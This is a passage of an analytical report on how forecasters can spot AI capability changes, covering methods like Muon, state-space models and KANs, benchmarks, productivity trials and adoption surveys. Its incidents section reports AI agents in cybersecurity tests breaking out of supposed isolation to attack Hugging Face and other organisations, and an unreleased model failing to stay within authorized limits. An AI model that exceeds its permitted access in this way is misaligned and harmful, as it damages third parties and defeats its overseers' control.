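Careful outside comparisons came too late to help anyone forecast Kimi K2's use of Muon. In September 2025, two months after the model's release, Wen and colleagues reported that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew. A reply that December argued that better settings restore the advantage. Hyper-connections were also adopted before they were independently tested. A forecaster who waits for an independent test will often miss methods that companies can quickly try themselves.

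She could have looked instead for papers from companies that train large models. Moonshot's February paper came from such a company, described what had gone wrong at scale, and included a released model. DeepSeek's paper on mHC was similar and appeared four months before DeepSeek-V4. Such papers give less warning than academic papers but probably predict adoption much better. How much better is unknown, because nobody has counted how many of their published methods these companies later dropped.

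Even a correct forecast that developers would adopt Muon would not have justified moving the date for the programming job by much. The gain equals several months of ordinary progress if Muon halves the compute needed for training, as Moonshot claims, or a few weeks if the gain is 1.1-fold.

### State-space models

A transformer's attention layers store numbers for every fragment of text the model has read, so longer texts require more memory and more computation for each new word. State-space models instead keep a running summary that stays the same size. So do models with *linear attention*, a simplified kind of attention that Katharopoulos and colleagues proposed in *Transformers are RNNs* (2020).

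In December 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao published *Mamba*. They reported that their state-space model generated text up to five times as fast as a transformer of similar size, and that a 3-billion-parameter version matched transformers twice its size. Many readers expected such models to replace the transformer.

There was already reason to doubt a complete replacement, because a summary of fixed size cannot hold every detail of an unlimited text. A model that relies on one must sometimes lose something it later needs. Researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia tested this in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (June 2024), with models of 8 billion parameters trained on up to 3.5 trillion fragments of text. The pure state-space models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but did worse when they had to copy exactly from the text, such as when looking up a number in a phone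 book. A hybrid that kept a few attention layers beat the transformer by 2.65 points on average over 12 standard tasks.

By then a hybrid was available. The Israeli company AI21 Labs had released Jamba, which has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, in March 2024, less than four months after the Mamba paper. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (September 2025) uses linear attention in three quarters of its layers. Mixing the two kinds of layer also helped in the Olmo experiment described earlier.

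Developers have moved in different directions. The Chinese company MiniMax released a large model in January 2025 that used linear attention in seven of every eight layers, but returned to full attention for its M2 model that October. DeepSeek kept attention and compressed what it stores, which produced the kinds of savings that made state-space models attractive. With a million fragments of text, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model needs 27 percent as much computation per fragment as DeepSeek-V3.2 and 10 percent as much memory for stored text.

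The forecast "state-space models will replace transformers by 2026" was wrong, but "released models will contain state-space layers by 2025" came true within four months of the Mamba paper. Both forecasts started from the same evidence. The safest prediction was that developers would find some way to process long texts more efficiently, because most of them wanted to, several methods might let them do it, and the forecaster did not have to predict which method would succeed.

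### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

In April 2024, Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and colleagues published *KAN: Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, which proposed an alternative to the multilayer perceptron, the standard layer that makes up much of a transformer outside its attention. In a standard layer, training adjusts the weights on the connections, and each unit applies a fixed function to its total. Training a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) instead adjusts a separate curve on every connection, and the units only add up the results.

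The name comes from a 1950s theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which states that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable. Like the universal approximation theorem, it shows only that a solution exists.

The inventors reported striking results on small problems. On one equation from physics, a KAN was about 100 times as accurate as a standard network with 100 times as many parameters. The paper drew wide attention, and some commentators presented KANs as the next foundation for AI. But the inventors had tested KANs on mathematical and scientific problems, not in language models, and they acknowledged that a KAN usually trained about ten times slower than a standard network with the same number of parameters.

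Within three months, Yu, Yu and Wang at the National University of Singapore tested KANs against standard networks in *KAN or MLP: A Fairer Comparison* (July 2024), giving both the same number of parameters or the same amount of computation. Standard networks did better on images, text, sound and general machine-learning tasks. KANs did better only at representing mathematical formulas. When the researchers put the same kind of adjustable curve into a standard network, it matched or beat the KAN on formulas too, so the gain there came from the curves rather than the rest of the design.

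KANs have remained a research subject, especially in science, where inspecting a curve may help people recognise a law. Their inventors emphasised this use in a second paper in August 2024. No developer of a leading language model is known to have replaced its standard layers with KANs. DeepSeek-V4 still uses SwiGLU units, and its designers suggest replacing them with something simpler that needs no exponentials or division, whereas KANs learn a separate curve for every connection.

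A forecaster who predicted in May 2024 that leading language models would use KANs within two years would have issued a false early warning. She could have avoided it the day the paper appeared, since the method was slower on existing chips and had no results on language, or at the latest withdrawn it after the July comparison. The independent test was quick and correct and needed little compute, partly because small models were enough to show whether KANs worked on ordinary tasks. With hyper-connections, the difficulty appeared only in large models.

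### The market's view of DeepSeek

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost 17 percent of its market value. The loss of nearly 600 billion dollars was the largest in one day for any American company up to then. Investors had realised that DeepSeek, with far less money than its American competitors, had built a model that came close to theirs.

Most of the methods behind it had been public for months. Barnett's appendix gives the dates.

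| Method | Published | Before the fall in share prices |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE, a more finely divided mixture of experts | 11 January 2024 | 12 months |
| Multi-head latent attention, which compresses stored text | 7 May 2024 | 9 months |
| A simpler way to share work evenly among the experts | 28 August 2024 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek's version of predicting several fragments at once | 27 December 2024 | 1 month |

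The first two methods were in use by May 2024, so readers could judge these papers on more than theory. DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V2, released that month, had cost 42.5 percent less to train than its previous large model. Its low prices led other Chinese companies to cut theirs. In December DeepSeek published an estimate of $5.6 million for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, which it said excluded earlier research and experiments. Share prices moved a month later, after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January and its app reached the top of Apple's US download chart.

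Some specialists had noticed earlier. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the same week, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that DeepSeek-V3 was the real innovation and should have drawn attention a month before. He argued that its cost was roughly in line with the existing efficiency trend. As a competitor, he had an interest in playing down DeepSeek's achievement, but the published dates support his first point.

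Investors recognized this late, reacting to the popularity of a product whose ingredients had been available for up to a year. Many sold Nvidia because they thought efficient training would reduce demand for chips. Cheaper AI can also increase demand, because people use more of it, and Nvidia's share price had recovered by mid-2025. A forecaster who had read the papers in 2024 would have known sooner that strong models were becoming cheaper, but would still have had to work out what that meant for chips.

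When a forecaster could have recognised the change also depends on what evidence they were waiting for. Someone who treated released models and prices as deployment evidence could have recognised it in May 2024, with DeepSeek-V2. Someone who waited for share prices to move would have recognised it nearly nine months later. Financial markets, which are on Korinek's list of things to watch, were the last to react in this case.

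### Lags and hindsight

The table uses the month in which the main paper or result appeared and the month of the first important use.

| Case | Signal | Use | Lag | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute at answer time | April 2021 | September 2024 (o1) | 41 months | Correct early signal |
| Hyper-connections | September 2024 | April 2026 (DeepSeek-V4) | 19 months | Adopted after a repair; a later test pointed the wrong way |
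| Muon | October 2024 | July 2025 (Kimi K2) | 9 months | Adopted quickly; size of gain disputed |
| State-space models | December 2023 | March 2024 (Jamba) | 3 months | Used in hybrids, not as a replacement |
| Kolmogorov-Arnold networks | April 2024 | None known in a leading language model | None | False alarm |
| DeepSeek's efficiency methods | January to May 2024 | May 2024 (DeepSeek-V2) | 0 to 4 months | Late recognition by markets, in January 2025 |

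Five of the six cases in the table reached a released model, while about one in ten published changes clearly helped in the bulk tests. The difference comes from how the cases were chosen. People remember methods that succeeded and the occasional one that was famous before it failed, but they forget the hundreds of papers that nobody adopted or argued about. The table therefore can't be used to estimate how often an early signal is right.

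Hindsight also affects the dates. Jones's paper was easy to find once o1 existed, but in April 2021 it was one study of a board game among thousands of new AI papers. The lag is 41 months measured from Jones's paper, 35 from the OpenAI study of October 2021, and 14 from Epoch's review. Only one of the six cases, compute at answer time, combines a long lead time with a clear capability change, and its lead time depends on which paper the forecaster would have noticed.

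## What deployed systems show, and how late

A forecaster who waits for deployment evidence still has to choose which kind to wait for. A company usually publishes its own test results the day it releases a model. Outside tests follow within weeks or months, and studies of how the model affects people's work can take so long that newer models are on sale before the results appear. People can also be slow to recognise evidence that is already available. Investors took almost nine months to recognise the progress evident from DeepSeek's releases and prices.

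### The developer's own tests

AI companies used to show what their models could do mainly in peer-reviewed papers. They now mostly use press releases and blog posts that highlight results on benchmarks they select, according to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026). Companies publish these reports without delay, and at first the reports may be the only evidence, since few outsiders have had time to test the model.

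The company also chooses the settings. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 80.8 percent with lengthy reasoning and a program that let it run commands and edit files. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) estimates that an older, cheaper model without these aids would score about 10 percent. This estimate is only an illustration. Three of the nine steps between the two scores use measurements from this benchmark, and each of those also switches to an older model, so nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from the settings alone.

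A high benchmark score may not reflect general ability. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. It found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the problems it checked had tests that rejected correct solutions.

### Independent evaluations

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, runs the outside evaluation closest to the forecaster's question about a month-long programming job. It estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But this requires tasks that are hard enough for the newest models, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its expanded task set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models already complete almost all of it.

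In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, about two months after testing it. METR put the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not support reliable estimates above that. The chart is evidence that models have reached two working days, but the forecaster can't use it to tell how close they are to a month of full-time work, or about 160 hours.

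### What academic papers test

Academic researchers publish thousands of tests of released models, including some in fields such as medicine and law that the main benchmarks largely leave out. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the models in these papers were behind the best available. They searched a public research index for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 112,303 records. A language model then read the titles and abstracts and selected 18,574 papers that had tested a named model on a practical task. Their main result uses the 12,668 papers whose best model had a score on Epoch's Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

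For each paper, the audit subtracted the score of the best model tested in it from the score of the best model publicly available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points, down from 10.85 in the audit's first version, from May 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the best model tested in a typical paper was about nine months behind the best available.

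The gap depends heavily on the test date, which most papers do not state. Gringras and Salahshoor found one in only 18 percent of the papers whose full text they could analyse. For the rest, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later, and then tried other assumptions.

| Test date | Median gap in points |
|---|---|
| Day of publication, if the paper gives no date | 14.84 |
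| 180 days before publication, if the paper gives no date | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication, if the paper gives no date | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 scored papers that give a date | 3.52 |

The first version of the audit attributed about a quarter of the gap to the normal delay of peer review and three quarters to other causes. The current version drops this split because general figures on publication delay cannot show how much of the gap that delay causes.

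The table suggests a different split, with roughly three quarters of the gap that readers face building up while researchers write, submit and revise. A typical paper's model is nearly 15 points behind on the day the paper appears, but in papers that give a test date, the gap on that date was only 3.5 points. This estimate assumes that papers with a test date are typical, which they may not be, since 28 percent of medical papers gave one and only 5 percent of coding papers did. The last two rows could also be similar because the usual delay is closer to a year than to six months.

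The gap between the best available models and the models that researchers test is widening by 4.07 points a year (95 percent confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45). The first version gave 5.53. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the models that researchers test improved about two thirds as fast. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was still the most common choice in papers from early 2026.

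Some of the gap comes from guesses about which model a paper used. When a paper said only "ChatGPT", the audit assumed GPT-3.5. Using a rule based on the paper's date instead lowered the median gap to 9.01 points. The finding that a stronger model from the same company was often available is even less robust. Among 4,014 papers where one was available, the median difference was 12.63 points, but 2,588 of them involved the same pair, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Correcting GPT-4's release date by one day reduced the median to 8.54.

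These delays matter most when a paper reports failure. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 percent of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than the model tested. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21 percent report whether reasoning was on. A 2026 paper reporting that AI cannot do some legal task may therefore describe a 2024 model with reasoning turned off. The audit did not repeat any of the tests, so it does not show how many of the reported failures would disappear with a newer model.

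Scientists also take time to adopt models as research tools. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them. Use of models released in 2019 peaked four years after release, while use of 2023 models peaked after a year and a half. Part of this apparent acceleration may come from the data ending in 2025, too early for a 2023 model to show a four-year rise. Even a year and a half is long enough for several newer models to appear.

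### Usage and revenue

Companies can watch usage as it happens, but outsiders depend on company disclosures and public data. METR (2026) cites an estimate that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes about 4 percent of the changes saved to the code-sharing site GitHub. The estimate shows that many people trust it with some of their work, but not how large the changes were, how much a person had to correct, or whether the work took less time.

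Counting users can exaggerate how much work AI does. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults said they had used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

Revenue is harder to inflate with casual users, because customers have to pay. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Companies calculate such figures by scaling up a recent period to a full year, which captures growth quickly but overstates annual revenue if the growth doesn't last. Revenue can also rise because a company signs up more customers for a model it released months ago. It can even fall after a capability change that makes the same work much cheaper. DeepSeek's price cuts in 2024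 were evidence of progress, but they would have reduced its income from each customer.

### Two trials with programmers

Unlike usage data, a controlled trial can measure whether AI saves time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first of METR's two trials, which involved 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed tasks they needed to do, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

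Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. In fact, they took 19 percent longer when they could use it. People may therefore keep using a tool, and recommend it to others, while it slows them down.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and published results in February 2026.

| | First trial | Second trial |
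|---|---|---|
| Start | February 2025 | August 2025 |
| Programmers | 16 | 57, including 10 from the first trial |
| Tasks | 246 | More than 800 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 |
| Effect of AI on time taken | 19% longer | 18% shorter for returning programmers, 4% shorter for new ones |
| 95% confidence interval | 2% to 39% longer | Returning: 38% shorter to 9% longer. New: 15% shorter to 9% longer |

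The two figures, 19 percent slower and 18 percent faster a few months later, are not directly comparable, because the first covers all 16 programmers and the second only the 10 who came back. Both confidence intervals in the second trial also include zero effect. METR calls its own data "only very weak evidence" for how much AI's benefit has grown.

The main problem was that programmers had come to rely on AI. Some refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without it, and the lower pay probably made this worse. Among those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

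A trial that is missing a few tasks like that can fail to measure most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Nine take ten hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without it and two with it. Using AI on all ten would reduce the total from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16 percent. If the programmer withholds the tenth task from the trial, the results will show no saving.

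Other problems are harder to correct for. Programmers who ran AI agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say exactly how long each task took. Some produced work of different quality with AI, or chose different kinds of task. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than the trial measured.

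The first trial had some of the same selection. One participant, in the post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. If others did the same, AI may have been more useful in early 2025 than the 19 percent slowdown suggests, and the improvement between the trials would be smaller than it appears.

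METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for all tasks or none. That would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but it would deter even more of the people who dislike working without AI, and METR would need a larger sample to detect the same effect.

A trial of this kind measures how fast people work with AI on tasks they already know how to do, so even a perfect one would not answer the forecaster's question. A model could save programmers a lot of time and still be unable to finish a month-long job alone. It could also do long jobs well but slow down experts who check every line.

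### Adoption surveys

The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of businesses twice a month, so its figures come out soon after firms answer. But the survey measures adoption, and a firm may start using AI long after a suitable model goes on sale. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. TechInformed reports that the Bureau of Economic Analysis later put the second-quarter figure at just over 21 percent.

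Other surveys give very different answers.

| Who answered | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses, old Census question | Mid-2025 | About 9% |
| US businesses, new Census question | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same businesses, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Individuals, about generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
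| Executives of US firms | November 2025 to January 2026 | 78% |
| Small-business owners from a Goldman Sachs programme | August 2026 | 86% |

Most of the apparent doubling between the first two rows comes from a change in the survey question. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking whether they used it in any business function. A firm that used AI only to write advertisements or sort job applications could answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

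Answers to the old question had briefly supported the opposite conclusion. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that the employment-weighted share had fallen by a percentage point to 11 percent, and had fallen sharply at the largest firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper based on the new question, puts that share at 32 percent for a period beginning the same month. Some of the difference may come from how each source weighted its data, but AI systems cannot have changed enough in a few weeks to explain it. A forecaster who compared the two figures without reading the questions would have reported a decline followed by a boom.

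Survey results also differ because the surveys sample different groups. The unweighted Census figure counts a café with three staff the same as a bank with thousands. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compares the 18 percent of firms with the 41 percent of individuals who report using generative AI for work. Many of those individuals may have started without any decision by their employer. The owners in the last row had all attended a business course. Only 15 percent of them had fully integrated AI into their main operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

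The Census figures can rise without any new AI capability. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and slightly more than that actually were. Firms had planned nearly all of the growth before the spring 2026 models came out. The increase shows firms adopting tools that already existed, so it gives the forecaster no reason to move her date.

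Wide adoption need not mean large effects either. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, including the American executives in the table. Across the four countries, 69 percent of firms used AI, but 89 percent reported that AI had not affected their productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

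### Incidents

Incidents can happen at any time after people start using a system, and sometimes before. Many reveal reliability problems that testing missed. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected conversations that long.

Other incidents reveal a capability. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR reported on 26 August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April.

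One such incident is enough to show that a system can do something under some conditions, which adoption figures cannot show. But outsiders learn about incidents only if somebody notices and reports them, so a year with few reports is weak evidence that systems are harmless or incapable. A growing number of incidents doesn't necessarily mean that systems have become more dangerous or capable either, since more use of the same model will produce more accidents.

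### Slow institutions or limited systems

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for waiting has two parts, and the evidence from deployment bears on them differently. The first part concerns reliability. AlphaZero took only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. It could learn this way because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could let them onto harder roads only as fast as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same problem for AI agents that book travel or deal with customers, where mistakes are less dangerous but still expensive.

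Benchmarks tend to miss this because the easiest tasks to grade are often the least important. Sorting legal requests by area of law has clear right answers, while preparing a court filing depends on strategy, and good lawyers disagree about strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the only sure way to find out whether an application is useful is to build it and test it with professionals in realistic conditions.

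Their other argument is that organisations change slowly. Electric motors brought factories large gains only after owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they trained and managed workers. Adopting AI is slow too, they argue, because much of what a firm knows is not written down, and companies may be unable or unwilling to share sensitive data with AI developers. In an earlier study of about 50 systems that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, they found that most still used decades-old statistical methods.

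Narayanan and Kapoor say this second argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. The strongest reply is that if institutions set the pace, adoption will be slow whether models are weak or strong, so a forecaster cannot infer from slow adoption which they are. The fact that courts still rely on decades-old statistical methods, for example, does not show that researchers have invented nothing since. Adoption is therefore important evidence about when AI will change employment, but it deserves little weight in forecasting when AI will be able to do a month-long programming job.

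The reliability argument still holds despite this reply, because a model that makes too many mistakes to work unsupervised is less capable than its test scores suggest. Adoption surveys can't separate the two explanations, since they would record a company as not using AI in either case. To tell them apart, researchers have to put the system in realistic conditions and record where it fails. The limit is in the system if an agent leaves errors in the code that it can't find and fix itself, and in the institution if the agent finishes the job but the company's rules forbid anyone to use the result.

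### Models that few people can use

Some capabilities reach almost no users. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, the highest in its safety framework. It began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cybersecurity abilities. Public usage data would therefore show very little of what the model can do in this field.

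Other models stay inside the company. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by another unreleased model. Many come with proofs that a computer can check, although OpenAI says the others could contain errors. Mathematicians can judge this work even though they can't buy the model, but it won't appear in anyone's usage or revenue figures.

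If an AI system can do the month-long programming job by the end of 2028, its developer may have decided not to sell it. The forecaster would then be right about the capability but have no product, trial or survey as evidence. If her forecast is about the first system with the ability, rather than the first one customers can use, she will have to rely on developers' disclosures and on outside evaluators with access to unreleased models.

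## Whether experts and language models can pick the ideas that will work

Independent tests cost money and are sometimes finished only after a developer has adopted the method. A forecaster could act sooner if she, or someone she trusts, could read a paper and tell whether the idea will work. Since 2025, several teams have measured how well people and language models do this.

### Choosing between two ideas

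Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a test from conference papers. Each question describes a research goal and two ideas that the same paper compared, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. The model has to predict which idea did better on most of the benchmarks. The descriptions leave out the results, and students checked all 1,585 test questions against the original papers.

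A model could pass such a test by repeating answers from its training data. The study's main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was trained on text up to June 2024, so every question included at least one idea published after that. The system could look up only older papers. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, it chose the better idea 77 percent of the time. It was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not make it favour them.

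The team recruited 25 researchers and assigned five to each of 45 pairs, on topics they knew. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent), compared with 29 (64.4 percent) for the system. With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34 to 64 percent. They also spent only nine minutes on each pair, while the system drew on summaries of whole papers. The experiment suggests that researchers can't reliably pick the better idea from a short description, but it is weak evidence of how much less accurate they are than the system.

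The test best protected against leaked answers used 33 comparisons based on unpublished experiments. The system got 21 right, or 63.6 percent. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

Wen and colleagues asked the model about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and marked the pair wrong if the two answers disagreed. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, use the same rule and put random guessing at 25 percent, not 50. Wen and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they say that models without special training, such as GPT-4.1 at about 52 percent, do no better than guessing. If GPT-4.1 had answered consistently on 70 percent of pairs, for example, it would have been right on about three quarters of those.

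Mule and colleagues trained a much smaller model on pairs from public leaderboards. The version with the highest score on their own test got 77 percent, compared with 61 percent for GPT-5, but it got 63 percent on the questions from the 2025 study. Another version scored 71 and 67 percent on the same two tests. On recent leaderboards in other fields, such as speech synthesis, no version scored above 49 percent. The unfamiliar subjects may explain the drop, or the model's training data may have included some of the answers to the first test, which mixed old and new ideas. In one version's output, the reasons for some choices also included an idea being "more recent", although the descriptions gave no dates.

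Both studies score predictions against the results researchers reported in their papers, so even a perfect score would not show that a system can predict which gains will hold up elsewhere. In the bulk tests of transformer changes, most of the reported gains did not reappear in another team's code. A system trained on reported results might correctly predict that the forecaster's paper reports a large saving, but she already knows that.

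### Predicting experiments nobody has run

Other teams avoided this problem by running the experiments themselves. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on programs that AI agents had written for 26 data-analysis and machine-learning tasks. The better model picked the stronger program in 61.5 percent of 18,438 pairs, while a rule that always chose the more complex program was right 50.8 percent of the time. Asked to pick the best program from a longer list, the model was right only 31 percent of the time. A forecaster choosing among hundreds of new papers faces this harder problem.

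In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues asked five current models to predict how much different ideas would change a program's score. Three language models had proposed the ideas, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82 percent of 269 ideas, and its predictions accounted for 49 percent of the variation in results. Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea that Opus 5.5 ranked highest would yield about 70 percent of the gain from the best idea available.

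| Study | Source of the correct answers | Best accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Results reported in papers | 77% | 25–50% |
| Mule and colleagues | Public leaderboards | 77% | 25–50% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Programs the agents had run | 61.5% | 50% |
| Bansal and colleagues | New runs, direction of change only | 82% | 50% or a little more |

The range for guessing in the first two rows depends on whether the guesser sticks to its answer when the order changes.

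Bansal and colleagues' figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of one point, the actual gain averaged about 0.8 points (0.49 divided by 0.61). A forecaster, who sees the prediction before the result, should therefore reduce it a little. Bansal and colleagues conclude instead that the models underestimate large changes, because Opus 5.5's predictions rose by only 0.61 points for each point of actual change. But that comparison sorts ideas by how they turned out, which makes any imperfect predictor look too cautious because the largest results are partly luck.

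The experiments also differed greatly from training a large language model. Each run had to finish within 15 minutes, and the team ran each idea only once. All eight tasks came from past public competitions, so the language models may have learned from online discussions what works on them. Accuracy varied greatly between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's predictions explained 81 percent of the variation on one task and 2 percent on another.

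### Records and pilot runs

Language models predict which ideas will work more accurately when they are given the results of earlier experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 results, including many from training language models with 100 to 190 million parameters. They measured how closely the predicted ranking of ideas matched the true one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Providing earlier results from the same setting raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test on five small language models, predictions for each model improved from an average of 0.63 to 0.73 when results from the other four were provided.

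These records mattered more than the choice of model. In one setting, 13 language models scored between −0.36 and 0.62 without the records, and even the weakest scored 0.64 with them. If this holds at larger scale, a company with thousands of private training results can judge a new paper much better than an outsider using the same language model.

Records can also mislead when the starting point differs. One of the small models already used the optimizer Muon. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon would lower the loss by 0.018, because most similar changes elsewhere had helped. The loss rose by 0.036. A language model given no records predicted a rise of 0.035.

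Small trial runs help too. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) gave an AI research agent 15 candidate changes at each step and had a language model choose which one to run. The agent's average score on 20 research tasks rose from 0.684 with random choices to 0.711. When the language model could first run small pilot experiments, the score rose to 0.729. Running every candidate and keeping the best, without counting the extra computing time against the budget, gave 0.748. Judgement alone captured about 40 percent of the possible improvement, and judgement with pilots captured about 70 percent.

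A judge of ideas becomes less reliable when people or machines learn what it rates highly. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one language model learned to propose improvements that would score highly with a second model, which predicted whether they would succeed. As the proposals changed, a predictor with a fixed set of records eventually ranked them worse than chance. Running some of the highest-rated proposals and adding the real results to its records largely prevented this. The same could happen if funders screened papers with a known model and researchers began writing to score well on it.

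### Predicting attention

Another approach tries to predict which research scientists will cite. In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, Gu and Krenn (2025) built a network of scientific concepts from more than 21 million papers. They trained a model to predict which pairs of concepts not yet studied together would lead to highly cited work. A forecaster may be able to use such a system to predict where researchers will turn before the papers are written.

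Citations measure attention, though, and a method can attract a lot of it without changing what AI systems can do. For example, a forecast made in 2024 that many papers would discuss Kolmogorov-Arnold networks could have been correct even though no developer is known to have used them in a leading language model. Researchers also cite papers to criticise them or to use their methods as baselines.

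Counting a paper's citations also means waiting for them to accumulate. Few papers could have cited Muon before Moonshot released a model trained with it. To show that citation forecasts help predict capability changes, researchers would have to check how many of the methods with high forecasts later appeared in released models and what difference those methods made.

### What researchers say would change their minds

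Experts may be more useful for saying what evidence matters than for choosing between ideas. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were at universities. The team looked for people who had worked on related topics and asked participants to recommend others, so the sample was not random.

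The interviews were about whether AI will take over AI research, so they do not show how experts judge individual methods. In 22 interviews, participants discussed milestones, meaning evidence that would considerably change their views. Coding ability came up eight times, with examples such as 10,000 lines of correct code or further growth in METR's time horizon. Existence proofs, which are single demonstrations that something is possible, came up five times. One example was an AI system training a seven-billion-parameter model with very little human help. Three participants mentioned measuring how much faster AI makes researchers, and three mentioned wider productivity growth.

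Nearly all of this is demonstrated performance, and none of the main categories is a theoretical result. But these researchers might not have to wait for deployment, because a company could run most of the demonstrations before releasing anything. One student said they would be impressed if an AI system proposed a new training method and showed that it worked at 30 billion parameters. The student doubted that anyone can recognise a paradigm-shifting idea in advance.

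Another participant wanted to see AI systems get better at judging research ideas, including in fields they had not trained on. The experiments above offer some evidence of this, although the 49 percent ceiling on unfamiliar leaderboards suggests that the skill does not carry over easily. People may also be wrong about what would change their minds, and checking this would require interviewing the same researchers again after some of the milestones had been reached.

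### The record of forecasting panels

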